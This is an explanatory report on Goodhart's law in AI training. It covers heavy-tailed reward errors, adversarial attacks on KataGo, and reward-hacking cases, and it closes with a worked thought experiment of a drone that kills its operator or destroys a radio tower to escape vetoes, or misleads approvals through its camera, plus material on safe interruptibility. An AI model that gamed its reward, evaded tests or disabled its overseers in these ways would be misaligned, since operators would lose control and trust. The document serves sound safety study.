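The correlation between score and goal does weaken among the policies that survive selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that when the goal and an independent error are both normally distributed, this correlation shrinks towards zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a fifth of the goal's, the score remains a useful guide until selection is stricter than roughly one in 270,000. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome "benign"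 because the goal's value keeps rising while the correlation fades. Small differences in score between the finalists are therefore weak evidence of which is better.

Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart the most benign of the four effects and the hardest to avoid. It is not easy to dismiss, because errors are not always normally distributed and independent of the goal.

### Outside the tested range

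In regressional Goodhart, the relationship between score and goal is the same at every score. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relationship found at ordinary scores no longer holds at extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of extremal Goodhart.

In the first, model insufficiency, the metric uses a simplified relationship that is nearly right wherever people have checked it. Suppose an engineer checks a combat simulator against flights in which pilots made gentle or moderate turns. Let x be how sharply the aircraft turns, which ranged from 0 to 1 in those flights. The real advantage of turning is x − 0.1x³, but the simulator credits the aircraft with x. In the checked range, the two differ by at most 0.1, which an engineer could easily mistake for noise. But the agent can turn as sharply as x = 3.

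| Sharpness of turn | Advantage in the simulator | Real advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.30 |

Going slightly beyond the checked range helps, since a turn of 2 is better than a turn of 1 in a real aircraft too. But the simulator ranks the sharpest turn first, and in a real aircraft that turn would be the worst in the table.

In the second version, a change of regime, a different process takes over. A wing's lift increases almost in proportion to its angle to the airflow until the wing stalls, often at around 15 degrees, and then the lift drops. A simulator that engineers had checked only up to 10 degrees could be exactly right in that range and still reward an agent for turning at angles where a real wing would stall. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed its designers allowed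 for. The carrier brakes that scored perfectly by causing a numeric overflow are a documented case of the same kind.

The two versions need different checks. More precise measurements of moderate turns could reveal the missing 0.1x³ term, because it already has a small effect in those turns. But flights below 10 degrees would not reveal the stall, however many there were.

Garrabrant describes a third possibility, in which a limit on what is feasible causes the trouble. The score and the goal are correlated and normally distributed, but only combinations inside a circle can exist. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the circle has a radius of 5. Policies that score 3 have an average goal value of about 2.4. The average peaks at about 2.7, for scores of about 3.7, and then falls. A policy that scores 4.9 cannot have a goal value much above 1, because 4.9² + 1² is about 25, and a policy that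 scores 5 must have a goal value of 0. A navy choosing among only 100 policies would be unlikely to see this decline, because fewer than one policy in 9,000 scores above 3.7. It would almost always see the score and the goal value rise together.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Discounting the score does not fix extremal Goodhart, because a discount estimated from ordinary behaviour is wrong for extreme behaviour. Garrabrant advises choosing an option with a high score, but not one so high that the option belongs to a very different domain from the one where people learned to trust the score.

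One way to do this is quantilization. The designers start with a source of behaviour they trust, such as manoeuvres that human pilots fly, rank those manoeuvres by score and pick one at random from the top tenth. Suppose the score is wrong by 0.1 points on average across all the trusted manoeuvres. Even if all of that error falls in the top tenth, the average error there is only ten times as large, so the score overstates the chosen manoeuvre by at most 1 point on average. Picking from the top hundredth raises the limit to 10 points. The designers can therefore decide how much risk to accept if they can estimate the average error.

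A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, like the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, works in a similar way. Both methods also exclude good tactics. An agent that had to stay close to human pilots' flying, for example, would rarely have tried the head-on attacks that won the AlphaDogfight Trials. Designers who want such tactics have to extend the tested range instead, by checking the simulator in the conditions the agent seeks out, correcting the simulator's errors and retraining the agent.

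### How often large errors occur

Selection can also fail when the score is just the goal plus independent noise, with no stall or boundary. Whether it does depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. In a normal distribution, which has thin tails, fewer than 1 per cent of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so enormous values are rare but not negligible. Luck averaged over 300 fights is close to normally distributed. A bug that gives a million points to any policy that triggers it, like the one in Q*bert, behaves more like a heavy-tailed error.

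In an invented example, half of all policies are good (G = 1), half are useless (G = 0), and the navy keeps every policy that scores at least m. A good policy needs an error of at least m − 1 to pass, and a useless one needs at least m. The table compares the share of good policies among those that pass for three kinds of error: a standard normal error, an exponential error with a mean of 1, and a power-law error that exceeds x with probability x^(−2.5) for any x above 1.

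| Score required | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 85% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 64% |
| 11 | over 99.99% | 73% | 56% |

With normal error, an error of 11 is about 40,000 times rarer than an error of 10, so at the strictest threshold a good policy is far more likely to pass than a bad one. With exponential error, each extra point of error is always 2.7 times rarer, so stricter selection stops helping. With power-law error, an error of 11 is nearly as common as an error of 10. In that case, selection first raises the share of good policies from 50 to 85 per cent, and then stricter selection undoes most of the improvement.

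El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the same thing happens when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of it. As selection gets stricter, the average goal rises to a plateau if the error is exponential. If the error follows a power law with finite variance, the average goal rises and then falls back towards its starting value of 0.5, and among the top scorers a higher score goes with a lower goal. They warn that even when score and goal have an overall correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. That figure depends on the power-law error and the bounded goal. When the goal also follows a power law, the harm begins only at much stricter selection. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the score becomes a better guide at the top, because an enormous score then probably reflects an enormous success.

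Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved more general versions for an error that is independent of the goal. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the goal has a finite average but no upper limit, stricter selection raises the average goal without limit. If the error has a heavy tail of a well-behaved kind and the goal's tail is sufficiently thinner, the average goal ends up where it was before any selection. "Catastrophic" in the title refers to this second result. Under independence, selection cannot push the average goal below its starting value, because bad policies are no more likely than good ones to have large errors in their favour.

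### When errors depend on the goal

It is reasonable to assume that the error in a score is independent of true value when the error comes from luck, but not when it comes from gaming. The hypothetical escort drone earns extra kills by leaving the convoy, which raises its score but lowers its true value. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice, and the results change without it.

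Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption. In their first case, goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and the goal varies more than the error does. For a high threshold m, the average goal among the selected policies is then approximately

m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c).

With a = 4, b = 1 and no covariance, the selected policies are worth 80 per cent of the threshold. If c is 1, so that good policies tend to score above their true value, the figure is 71 per cent. If c is −1, so that they tend to score below it, the figure is 100 per cent. The goal rises with the score in all three cases. But with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the condition on the variances fails and the fraction is −0.25, so stricter selection yields worse policies even though every tail is thin.

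Their second case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is small. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal falls toward zero, its lowest possible value, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter if the error's density falls as the cube of its size, and to a sixteenth if it falls as the fifth power. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse example, in which the goal has no lower limit and extreme errors are more common for worse policies. The average goal then falls without limit, although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

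The good result for thin tails can fail even when the error depends on the goal in a way that seems harmless. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for middling policies, whose goal lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others, so scores are accurate for the best and worst policies. Yet nearly all very high scores belong to middling policies, because a middling policy with a large enough error is far more common than a policy whose goal is that high. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the average goal as the score rises. The calculation actually gives 1, the top of the middling range, but in either case the average stops growing.

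### Remedies for heavy tails

Heavy tails can also defeat the remedy of staying close to familiar behaviour. A common way to keep a trained policy P near a base policy Q is to penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them,

Σ P(x) × log(P(x) ÷ Q(x)),

where the sum runs over everything the policies might do. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence as close to zero as one likes. This result does not require independence.

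Suppose the base policy's scores follow the power law in the table above, so that it scores over 100,000 about three times in ten trillion runs. A new policy behaves the same way, except that it scores that high once in 1,000 runs. Its average score rises by at least 100. The KL divergence between the two policies is only about 0.02, roughly the same as between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. If the huge scores come from a bug, the new policy is no more useful than the base policy.

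The theorem proves that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely produce other policies. They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. Most of the sampled scores looked thin-tailed, and one set was ambiguous. They suggest that dependence between error and goal is a likelier explanation than heavy tails for the fall in true quality that Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw in experiments with similar models. These measurements are weak evidence about the tails of a combat simulator's scores, because a simulator is a different kind of scorer.

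The chi-squared divergence, Σ P(x)² ÷ Q(x) − 1, is a better penalty for handling rare, enormous scores. It squares the new policy's probabilities, so it penalizes that policy much more for doing what the base policy almost never does. For the policy in the example, the divergence is about three million. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that limiting this divergence also limits how misleading the proxy can be, as long as proxy and goal are correlated under the base policy. The limit is useful only if the base policy is already fairly capable, because the new policy cannot rely on anything the base policy hardly ever does.

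Designers can also cap the score, so that no single bug is worth a million points. Kwa and colleagues warn against doing this when the real stakes are heavy-tailed too. Their example is a trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward didn't reflect them. Similarly, if a navy capped the penalty for losing any ship at the value of a patrol boat, its agent would risk an aircraft carrier as readily as a patrol boat.

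## Changing what is measured: causal and adversarial Goodhart

Choosing a combat agent by its test score changes neither the test nor the agents. But people who use a measure usually also train, reward and give orders, and these actions can change the relationship between the measure and the goal. This is called causal Goodhart. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Even if the model is accurate and the planner understands it correctly, enough windmills in one place change the wind there, and the model stops being a good guide. In adversarial Goodhart, somebody with different aims breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal.

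### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three interventions, and an invented naval headquarters could make all of them. It wants merchant ships to arrive undamaged, and it judges its success by counting distress calls. If ships call for help whenever aircraft attack, whether or not a bomb hits, then air attacks cause both the damage and the calls:

damage ← air attacks → distress calls

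Headquarters can act on this shared cause by sending convoys beyond the range of enemy aircraft. Damage and calls both fall, but the calls are now a poor guide to the remaining damage, because mines and storms cause that damage and nervous lookouts make most of the remaining calls. Suppose damage and calls each equal the number of attacks plus an independent random amount, and the attacks and both random amounts have a variance of 1. The correlation between damage and calls is then 0.5. If headquarters holds the number of attacks constant, the correlation drops to 0. The ships are safer, but headquarters would gain nothing more by choosing routes by the number of calls.

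The chain is different if ships call only when they have been hit and a clerk writes down each call:

damage → distress calls → entries in the log

An order to keep radio silence stops the calls, which are the intermediary between the sinkings and the log, so the log empties while ships keep sinking. A clerk who leaves out entries has the same effect on the log, but by manipulating the metric itself. The two cases need different checks. An auditor could catch the clerk by comparing the log with recordings of the radio traffic. Under radio silence, the recordings would be empty too, so somebody would have to inspect the ships in port.

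*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) uses a classroom example to show how a causal problem can become an adversarial one. Students who sit near the front typically get better grades. If a teacher moves the weakest students to the front, that pattern will probably disappear, which is the causal problem. The problem becomes adversarial if the teacher instead announces that part of the grade depends on where students sit, because students then have a reason to compete for the front row, and grades become a worse measure of learning.

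### Gaming with and without a reward

Manheim and Garrabrant model two ways in which another party can spoil a measure. Their model of Campbell's law involves no reward. A buyer chooses by a measure M, which is the buyer's goal G plus an error X. Another party, with a goal A, finds out what the buyer will measure and screens the options beforehand by a score S of its own:

M = G + X and S = A × X.

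An invented example shows what the second formula does. A navy is buying drone designs, and G is 1 for a good design and 0 for a poor one. X is 2 for designs that happen to suit the test course, −2 for designs that happen not to, and 0 for the rest. The contractor earns its profit on spare parts, so A is 1 for a design with expensive parts and −1 for a design with cheap ones. All combinations of G, X and A are equally common, and the navy buys every design that scores at least 1. If the contractor submitted every design, two thirds of the navy's purchases would be good designs and half would have expensive parts.

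Now the contractor submits only the designs for which A × X is 2, which are the expensive ones that suit the course and the cheap ones that don't. The list looks fair because half of the submissions have cheap parts, but every cheap design fails the test, so the navy buys only designs with expensive parts. Only half of its purchases are good, no more than if it had picked designs at random. The contractor caused this by choosing which designs to submit, without changing the test or any design.

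The cobra effect, by contrast, begins with a reward. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras in order to kill them and collect the money. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the reward adds the official measure to whatever the other party already wanted:

new aim = old aim + M.

The rewarded party then finds and uses a cause of M that the officials had ignored, such as breeding snakes. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a "non-causal" version, in which the rewarded party only selects harder among the options that already exist. For example, a hunter might bring in only young snakes because they are easier to catch.

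### The body count

The United States fought much of the Vietnam War as a war of attrition, trying to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. There was no front line whose movement could show who was winning, so commanders relied heavily on the number of enemy dead, known as the body count. Superiors also judged officers by it, so the people who reported the count were rewarded for high numbers. Promotion played the same role as the bounty in the cobra model.

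An officer could raise the count without weakening the enemy by reporting bodies nobody had seen or listing dead civilians as soldiers. These false reports changed only the record, but pressure for a high count could also change how troops fought, so that more civilians died. In 1972 the journalist Kevin Buckley reported in *Newsweek* on Speedy Express, an operation in the Mekong Delta in which an American division claimed about 11,000 enemy dead but captured only about 750 weapons, roughly one for every 15 bodies. Buckley concluded that many of the dead were civilians.

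In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired Army general who became a political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held command in Vietnam, and more than 60 per cent replied. In *The War Managers* (1977), he reported that 61 per cent of respondents considered the body count often inflated, and only 2 per cent considered it a valid way to measure progress. Nearly all of the 39 per cent who did not call the count inflated still did not accept it as valid, so an honest count would not have satisfied them. Looking back on a war that was going badly, some of the generals may have been glad to blame a statistic, but they also had a reason to defend it because they had run the system that produced it.

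Like American officers, the enemy could affect the count. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, argued in 1967 that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore largely control its own losses. If so, even an accurate count depended partly on how often the enemy chose to fight, and a low count could mean either that the enemy was exhausted or that it was waiting.

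Manheim suggests preventing gaming by keeping a metric secret, choosing it after people have acted, or making its weights random, though secrecy can make people distrust the system. Secrecy is less useful against a training process. An officer who doesn't know what counts towards promotion has to guess, but reinforcement learning can work from the scores without knowing the formula behind them.

### An enemy that trains against the agent

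Combat adds an opponent who wants the agent to fail. An enemy could use cheap decoys to lure away the hypothetical escort drone that earns points for kills. The enemy would need to find out what the drone had learned to pursue, but would not need to tamper with its reward.

The best measurements of this kind of attack come from the board game Go, in which players place stones to surround territory and can capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of the experiments, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then examines possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

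Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started with random weights and faced successively stronger versions of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to the weights.

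One early adversary got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. The team then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. This adversary found a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, a級 setting at which KataGo was much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of a lost game, often until one move before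 the capture.

The adversary was otherwise a bad player that lost to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned its strategy by studying its games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games recorded under *Human games* on the project's website.

KataGo's training rewarded winning, which is also what its designer wanted, but the network's estimate of who was ahead was a weak proxy. The estimate worked well in the kinds of positions KataGo met when playing itself, where rings were very rare, and failed in positions that an ordinary opponent would seldom have reached. The adversary reached them in nearly every game because its training had searched for them. The weakness is extremal, and the failure becomes adversarial when an opponent seeks it out.

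### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a defended version of KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, a victim and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. The table shows how ring-capturing adversaries did after training against each version.

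| Defence | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These rates depend on the attack as well as the defence. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, the adversary that beat the December 2023 network in 65 per cent of games won only 27 per cent when that network searched with 65,536 visits. The May 2024 network, which had trained on more of these positions, still lost 56 per cent of games at that level of search, but it faced a different adversary.

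The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the earlier adversaries in most games. Tseng and colleagues then trained a fresh adversary with less than 5 per cent of the defended program's compute. The new adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. They also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. The adversary using this attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

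Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent on 24 games supplied by Wang's team. They tested an existing attack, and Tseng's team had already found that defending against a fixed attack is fairly easy. In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now judges the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways to cover by adding examples. In August 2026 KataGo began moving its main training run to transformer networks. Its announcements describe them as stronger and more efficient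 but do not mention ring attacks. The vision transformer's 78 per cent loss rate is a reason not to assume they are safe.

A Go program should in some ways be easier to defend than a combat drone. Each player has a limited set of legal moves and sees the whole board, and KataGo is far better than any human. But the attacker could practise against an exact copy of its victim, which an enemy might not be able to do. The enemy would have to capture a drone or steal its software, and would also need a good enough simulator. Regular changes to the drone's policy would make the copy less useful, but an attack might still work, since Pelrine also beat other Go programs with a strategy learned from attacks on KataGo.

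### One exploit under two labels

The attack on KataGo was clearly adversarial, because the attacker was a separate program with an opposing goal. Most cases in the catalogue involve only a designer and the program being trained. Their classification depends on whether training is just the designer's search for a good policy or the trained program is another party with its own aims. The table applies both views to six cases.

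| Case | Training as the designer's search | Program with its own aims |
|---|---|---|
| Circling boat | Extremal: the highest score lies far from ordinary racing | Cobra effect |
| Carrier brake | Extremal: the recorded force overflows to zero | Cobra effect |
| Flipped brick | Causal: the arm raises the measured height without a grasp | Cobra effect |
| Hovering hand | Causal: the hand changes what the camera shows | Cobra effect |
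| Deleted answer files | Causal: the program disables the scoring | Cobra effect |
| Organisms that stopped copying during tests | Causal: the organisms change the test result | Campbell-type gaming |

The digital organisms are the exception in the last column because Charles Ofria's test did not create the incentive to copy faster. Faster copying was already an advantage, and the test only removed the fast copiers it detected.

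The formula for the cobra effect adds the official measure to an old aim, which helps in choosing between the two views. The boat's network started with random settings, so it had no old aim. Its new aim, if it had one, was just the score, and a program that searches for the highest score does the same thing as a designer searching for it. For such simple programs, both columns describe the same events and predict the same behaviour. The difference matters when an old aim exists, as it did for officers who wanted promotion. Officers could find a way round a new inspection, whereas a trained policy whose settings no longer change can use only what it has already learned.

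### Disputes about the categories

*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019) defines the variants differently. It distinguishes four stages of an objective: what the designer wants, the best reward function possible in the chosen formalism, the reward function the designer writes, and the code that runs. Regressional Goodhart comes from the gap between what the designer wants and the best possible reward function, and extremal Goodhart from the gap between that function and the written one. Causal Goodhart comes from flaws in the code that let an agent tamper with its reward. In the test environment Rocks & Diamonds, for example, the agent is supposed to deliver diamonds, but it can change the reward function so that rocks also earn reward.

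In Krakovna and Kumar's scheme, specification gaming is extremal and tampering is causal. The circling boat is extremal in both schemes, since following the track is only a local maximum of its score. The flipped brick is extremal in Krakovna and Kumar's scheme, because the arm exploited a badly chosen measurement and left the code alone. In Manheim and Garrabrant's diagrams it is causal, because the arm intervened on the height that connects a grasp to the reward. Two readers could therefore agree on what happened and still classify the brick differently. Krakovna and Kumar doubt that their line between regressional and extremal effects is in the right place. They also could not find one place for adversarial effects, because an adversary can exploit any gap between the designers' wishes and the code.

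This supports a complaint in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The other categories describe statistical or causal relationships, whereas this one describes who is involved, so a single failure can be both adversarial and one of the other types. *Some Comments* proposes separating rewards whose maximum is in the wrong place from rewards whose maximum is in the right place but that mislead the learner on the way there. Its example of the second kind is an agent learning to cross a room, where penalties were common, success was hard to reach, and walking out of bounds ended the run without a penalty, so the agent learned to leave at once. Manheim agreed in a response that adversarial Goodhart was less clear than the other types, and later took the view that every failure involving several parties is also one of the single-party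 types, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

Mateusz's more recent *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* drops the adversarial category and treats every Goodhart failure as a mistake about a causal diagram. The decision-maker may be wrong about which things affect which (structure), the shape of an effect (function), or how chance enters (randomness). Each mistake may have been there from the start, appeared when conditions changed, or resulted from the decision-maker's own action, which makes nine combinations. One example of a mistake about structure concerns American bombers in the Second World War. Returning aircraft had bullet holes in some areas and few in others. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the areas with few holes, because aircraft hit there had probably not come back.

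Manheim and Garrabrant think the planner can understand everything correctly and still break the relationship by building windmills, whereas Mateusz thinks the planner's diagram was incomplete because it left out the effect of windmills on the wind. Mateusz's view is more useful in practice because it identifies what is missing from the diagram. It is less helpful against opponents because it counts both changed weather and an opponent who has learned to exploit the decision-maker as changes in conditions, even though only the opponent will look for another weakness after the first one has been fixed.

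### Explaining and predicting

The four types are more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. Someone who knew that a boat-racing score was open to extremal Goodhart would still not have known to look for the exploit in the lagoon. People usually assign the labels after an exploit is found, and they can easily call a case a mixture when it does not fit one type.

These categories are useful in practice if they help researchers choose the right fix, and the record is mixed. If an opponent can adapt, a defence that stops one attack should fail against the next, and all three defences in Tseng's experiments did. But researchers had already seen similar failures in image-recognition programs, so the correct prediction is little evidence of the taxonomy's value. Manheim recommends randomisation as one measure against gaming, but it did not stop Ofria's digital organisms.

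## The drone that attacks its operator: a thought experiment

In the best-known military story about reward hacking, a drone escapes human supervision by killing its supervisor. Charles Ofria's digital organisms did get past a test by behaving differently during it, but there is no evidence that any simulation produced the drone's behavior. The story is still useful as a thought experiment because it depends on a few assumptions about training that a designer can check one at a time.

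### What Hamilton said

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* quotes the society's report of the talk. Hamilton described a simulated drone assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each strike and sometimes refused. But the drone "got its points by killing that threat", Hamilton said, so it killed the operator. When the trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

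Fox News, Insider and Vice picked up the report on 1 June, with headlines about a drone attacking its operator in a US military simulation. According to Channel 4, the Vice article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. The society published a correction the next day, after Hamilton told it that he "mis-spoke". He said that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. He added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that this was "a plausible outcome". An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the simulation had taken place. The story was still circulating on Instagram when Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed...*, rated it false for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

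Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators...* (2023) acknowledges that outsiders cannot check every simulation the Air Force has run. Full Fact had no details of where the thought experiment came from. The War Zone wondered whether headquarters would know about an obscure test at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton worked. But Hamilton was the only source for the simulation, so no evidence for it remained after he withdrew the claim.

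### Five premises

| Premise | When it would hold |
|---|---|
| Points come only from destroyed targets | The designers reward kills and leave the operator's orders out of the reward |
| A veto costs points | The drone has enough time and missiles to destroy every target |
| The drone can affect the operator | The simulator treats the operator or the radio link as something weapons can damage, and the vetoes then stop |
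| Training tries the attack | The drone can aim at anything, and it explores widely or practises for a very long time |
| Scoring continues afterwards | The run does not end when the operator dies |

The first premise is plausible because kills are a common and convenient thing to reward. The second does not always hold. A drone with ten targets but only six missiles loses nothing if the operator forbids four of the targets, because it can still fire all its missiles at the other six. Attacking the operator would use up a missile that it could have fired at a permitted target.

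A real set-up is most likely to differ from the story in the third premise. The simulator for the AlphaDogfight Trials contained two aircraft and nobody supervising them. An engineer who wanted to add vetoes could have the program forbid some targets at random, and the simulation would contain no operator to shoot. The tower is a more believable target than the operator because enemies jam radios, so designers have good reason to simulate a lost link.

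The story also depends on what the drone does after losing the link to its operator. The War Zone asked how a drone that needed human approval could have fired without it. If the drone holds fire when it receives no reply, killing the operator ends its chances of scoring, so the story makes sense only if the drone treats silence as approval.

The fourth premise doesn't require the drone to understand that the operator is in its way, although Hamilton said the system "started realizing" this. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a paper on kill switches for learning robots, points out that an agent unaware of the switch may disable its operator while exploring, and would then find that its trials last longer and earn more reward. Suppose an untrained drone hits the operator's station by accident once in 10,000 runs. A million practice runs would include about 100 such accidents for it to learn from.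 If the drone can fire only at missile sites on a list, there will be no such accidents, however long it trains.

The fifth premise is the easiest to remove. If the run ends when the operator dies, the drone keeps only the points it has already earned, so it gains nothing from the attack.

### The veto in numbers

Suppose a drone can destroy ten targets worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes four of them. A drone that obeys earns 60 points, while one that removes the veto at the start earns 100, minus any penalty for how it did so. In the table, only attacking the operator carries a penalty. The table also includes a drone that flies behind a hill, out of radio range, and loses enough time to miss one target.

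| Policy | No penalty | Penalty of 30 | Penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Attack the operator | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Destroy the tower | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fly out of radio range | 90 | 90 | 90 |

A penalty of 30 fails because attacking the operator still earns 70. A penalty of 50 works until training finds the policy of attacking the tower, which earns all 100 points without harming the operator. If the designers also penalise attacking the tower, flying behind the hill becomes the highest-scoring policy. This is causal Goodhart, because the drone disables the veto that kept its points in line with its commander's wishes.

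The penalty needed also depends on the mission, because it has to exceed the value of the vetoed targets, which is 40 points here. On a mission with six vetoes, obeying earns only 40 points, so attacking the operator again scores higher, even with a penalty of 50. A penalty tuned on ordinary missions would therefore fail on the missions where the operator objects most. A penalty above 100 would be enough for any ten-target mission, but only for the kinds of attack the designers had thought of.

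### Paying only for approved targets

A better repair is to give points only for targets that the operator has approved. Obeying still earns 60. Killing the operator at the start, destroying the tower and hiding behind the hill now earn nothing, because each of them cuts off the approvals. The change removes the benefit of silencing the operator by any method, including methods nobody has thought of. The repair works only if approval means an explicit yes. If the scoring program counts a target as approved whenever it has no record of a veto, destroying the tower earns 100 again.

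The new gap is that each approval is worth 10 points, so the drone can gain up to 40 by getting the operator to approve the four targets that deserve a veto. If the operator decides from the drone's camera feed, the drone might learn to approach from an angle that makes a lorry look like a missile launcher or keeps nearby civilians out of the picture. The simulated robot hand that hovered in front of an object fooled its evaluators in much the same way. The drone could learn this only if approvals during training depended on the camera feed. If the simulator generated them from its own record of each target's identity, the drone would gain nothing from a misleading picture, and the problem could first appear when a real person took over the approvals.

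The reward calculation now also uses the operator's answer, so forging an approval would be reward tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense, whereas destroying the tower under the original reward was not. A vetoed target now scores zero whether the drone destroys it or leaves it alone, so the designers still need a penalty for firing against orders.

### Indifference to interruption

The veto is one case of the more general problem of how to stop or override an agent without giving it a reason to resist. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes the goal as building agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". In one test environment, an agent crosses a small grid representing a warehouse. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, for up to 100 steps. On the way it must enter a cell that has a 50 per cent chance of freezing it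 until the run ends. A button away from the direct route disables the freezing mechanism.

Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the route by way of the button takes 15. On the direct route, the agent scores 40 points if it gets through and −100 if it freezes, an average of −30 if the two outcomes are equally likely. If it presses the button, it scores 35. The policy with the highest expected reward is therefore to press the button, even though the reward function has no term for it.

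*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) identifies which learning methods avoid this incentive when a supervisor overrides the agent's actions. A method that compares whole policies by the points they actually earned would favor removing the operator, which earns 100 points, over obeying, which earns 60. Q-learning instead values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next, even if a supervisor is going to block that next action. A drone trained this way would value the mission at 100 points whether the operator was alive or dead, so an attack would gain nothing and waste time. The drone would be indifferent to the veto but not obedient, since it would still try to fire at vetoed targets and would depend on the operator to stop it.

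For this solution to work, the drone has to learn what a blocked shot would have earned, so the operator cannot block every shot during training. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who introduced the idea in 2016, dealt with this by making interruptions uncertain at first. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the probability of an interruption taking effect rises towards 1 as training goes on. The veto also has to replace the drone's action with another one. If it only locks the weapon, the drone can still pull the trigger, but nothing happens. Q-learning will then assign the shot no value while the operator is alive, and the incentive to attack the operator returns. Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent that ignores overrides also fails to notice and avoid damage to itself. For example, a drone with a jammed rudder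 would go on planning as though the rudder worked.

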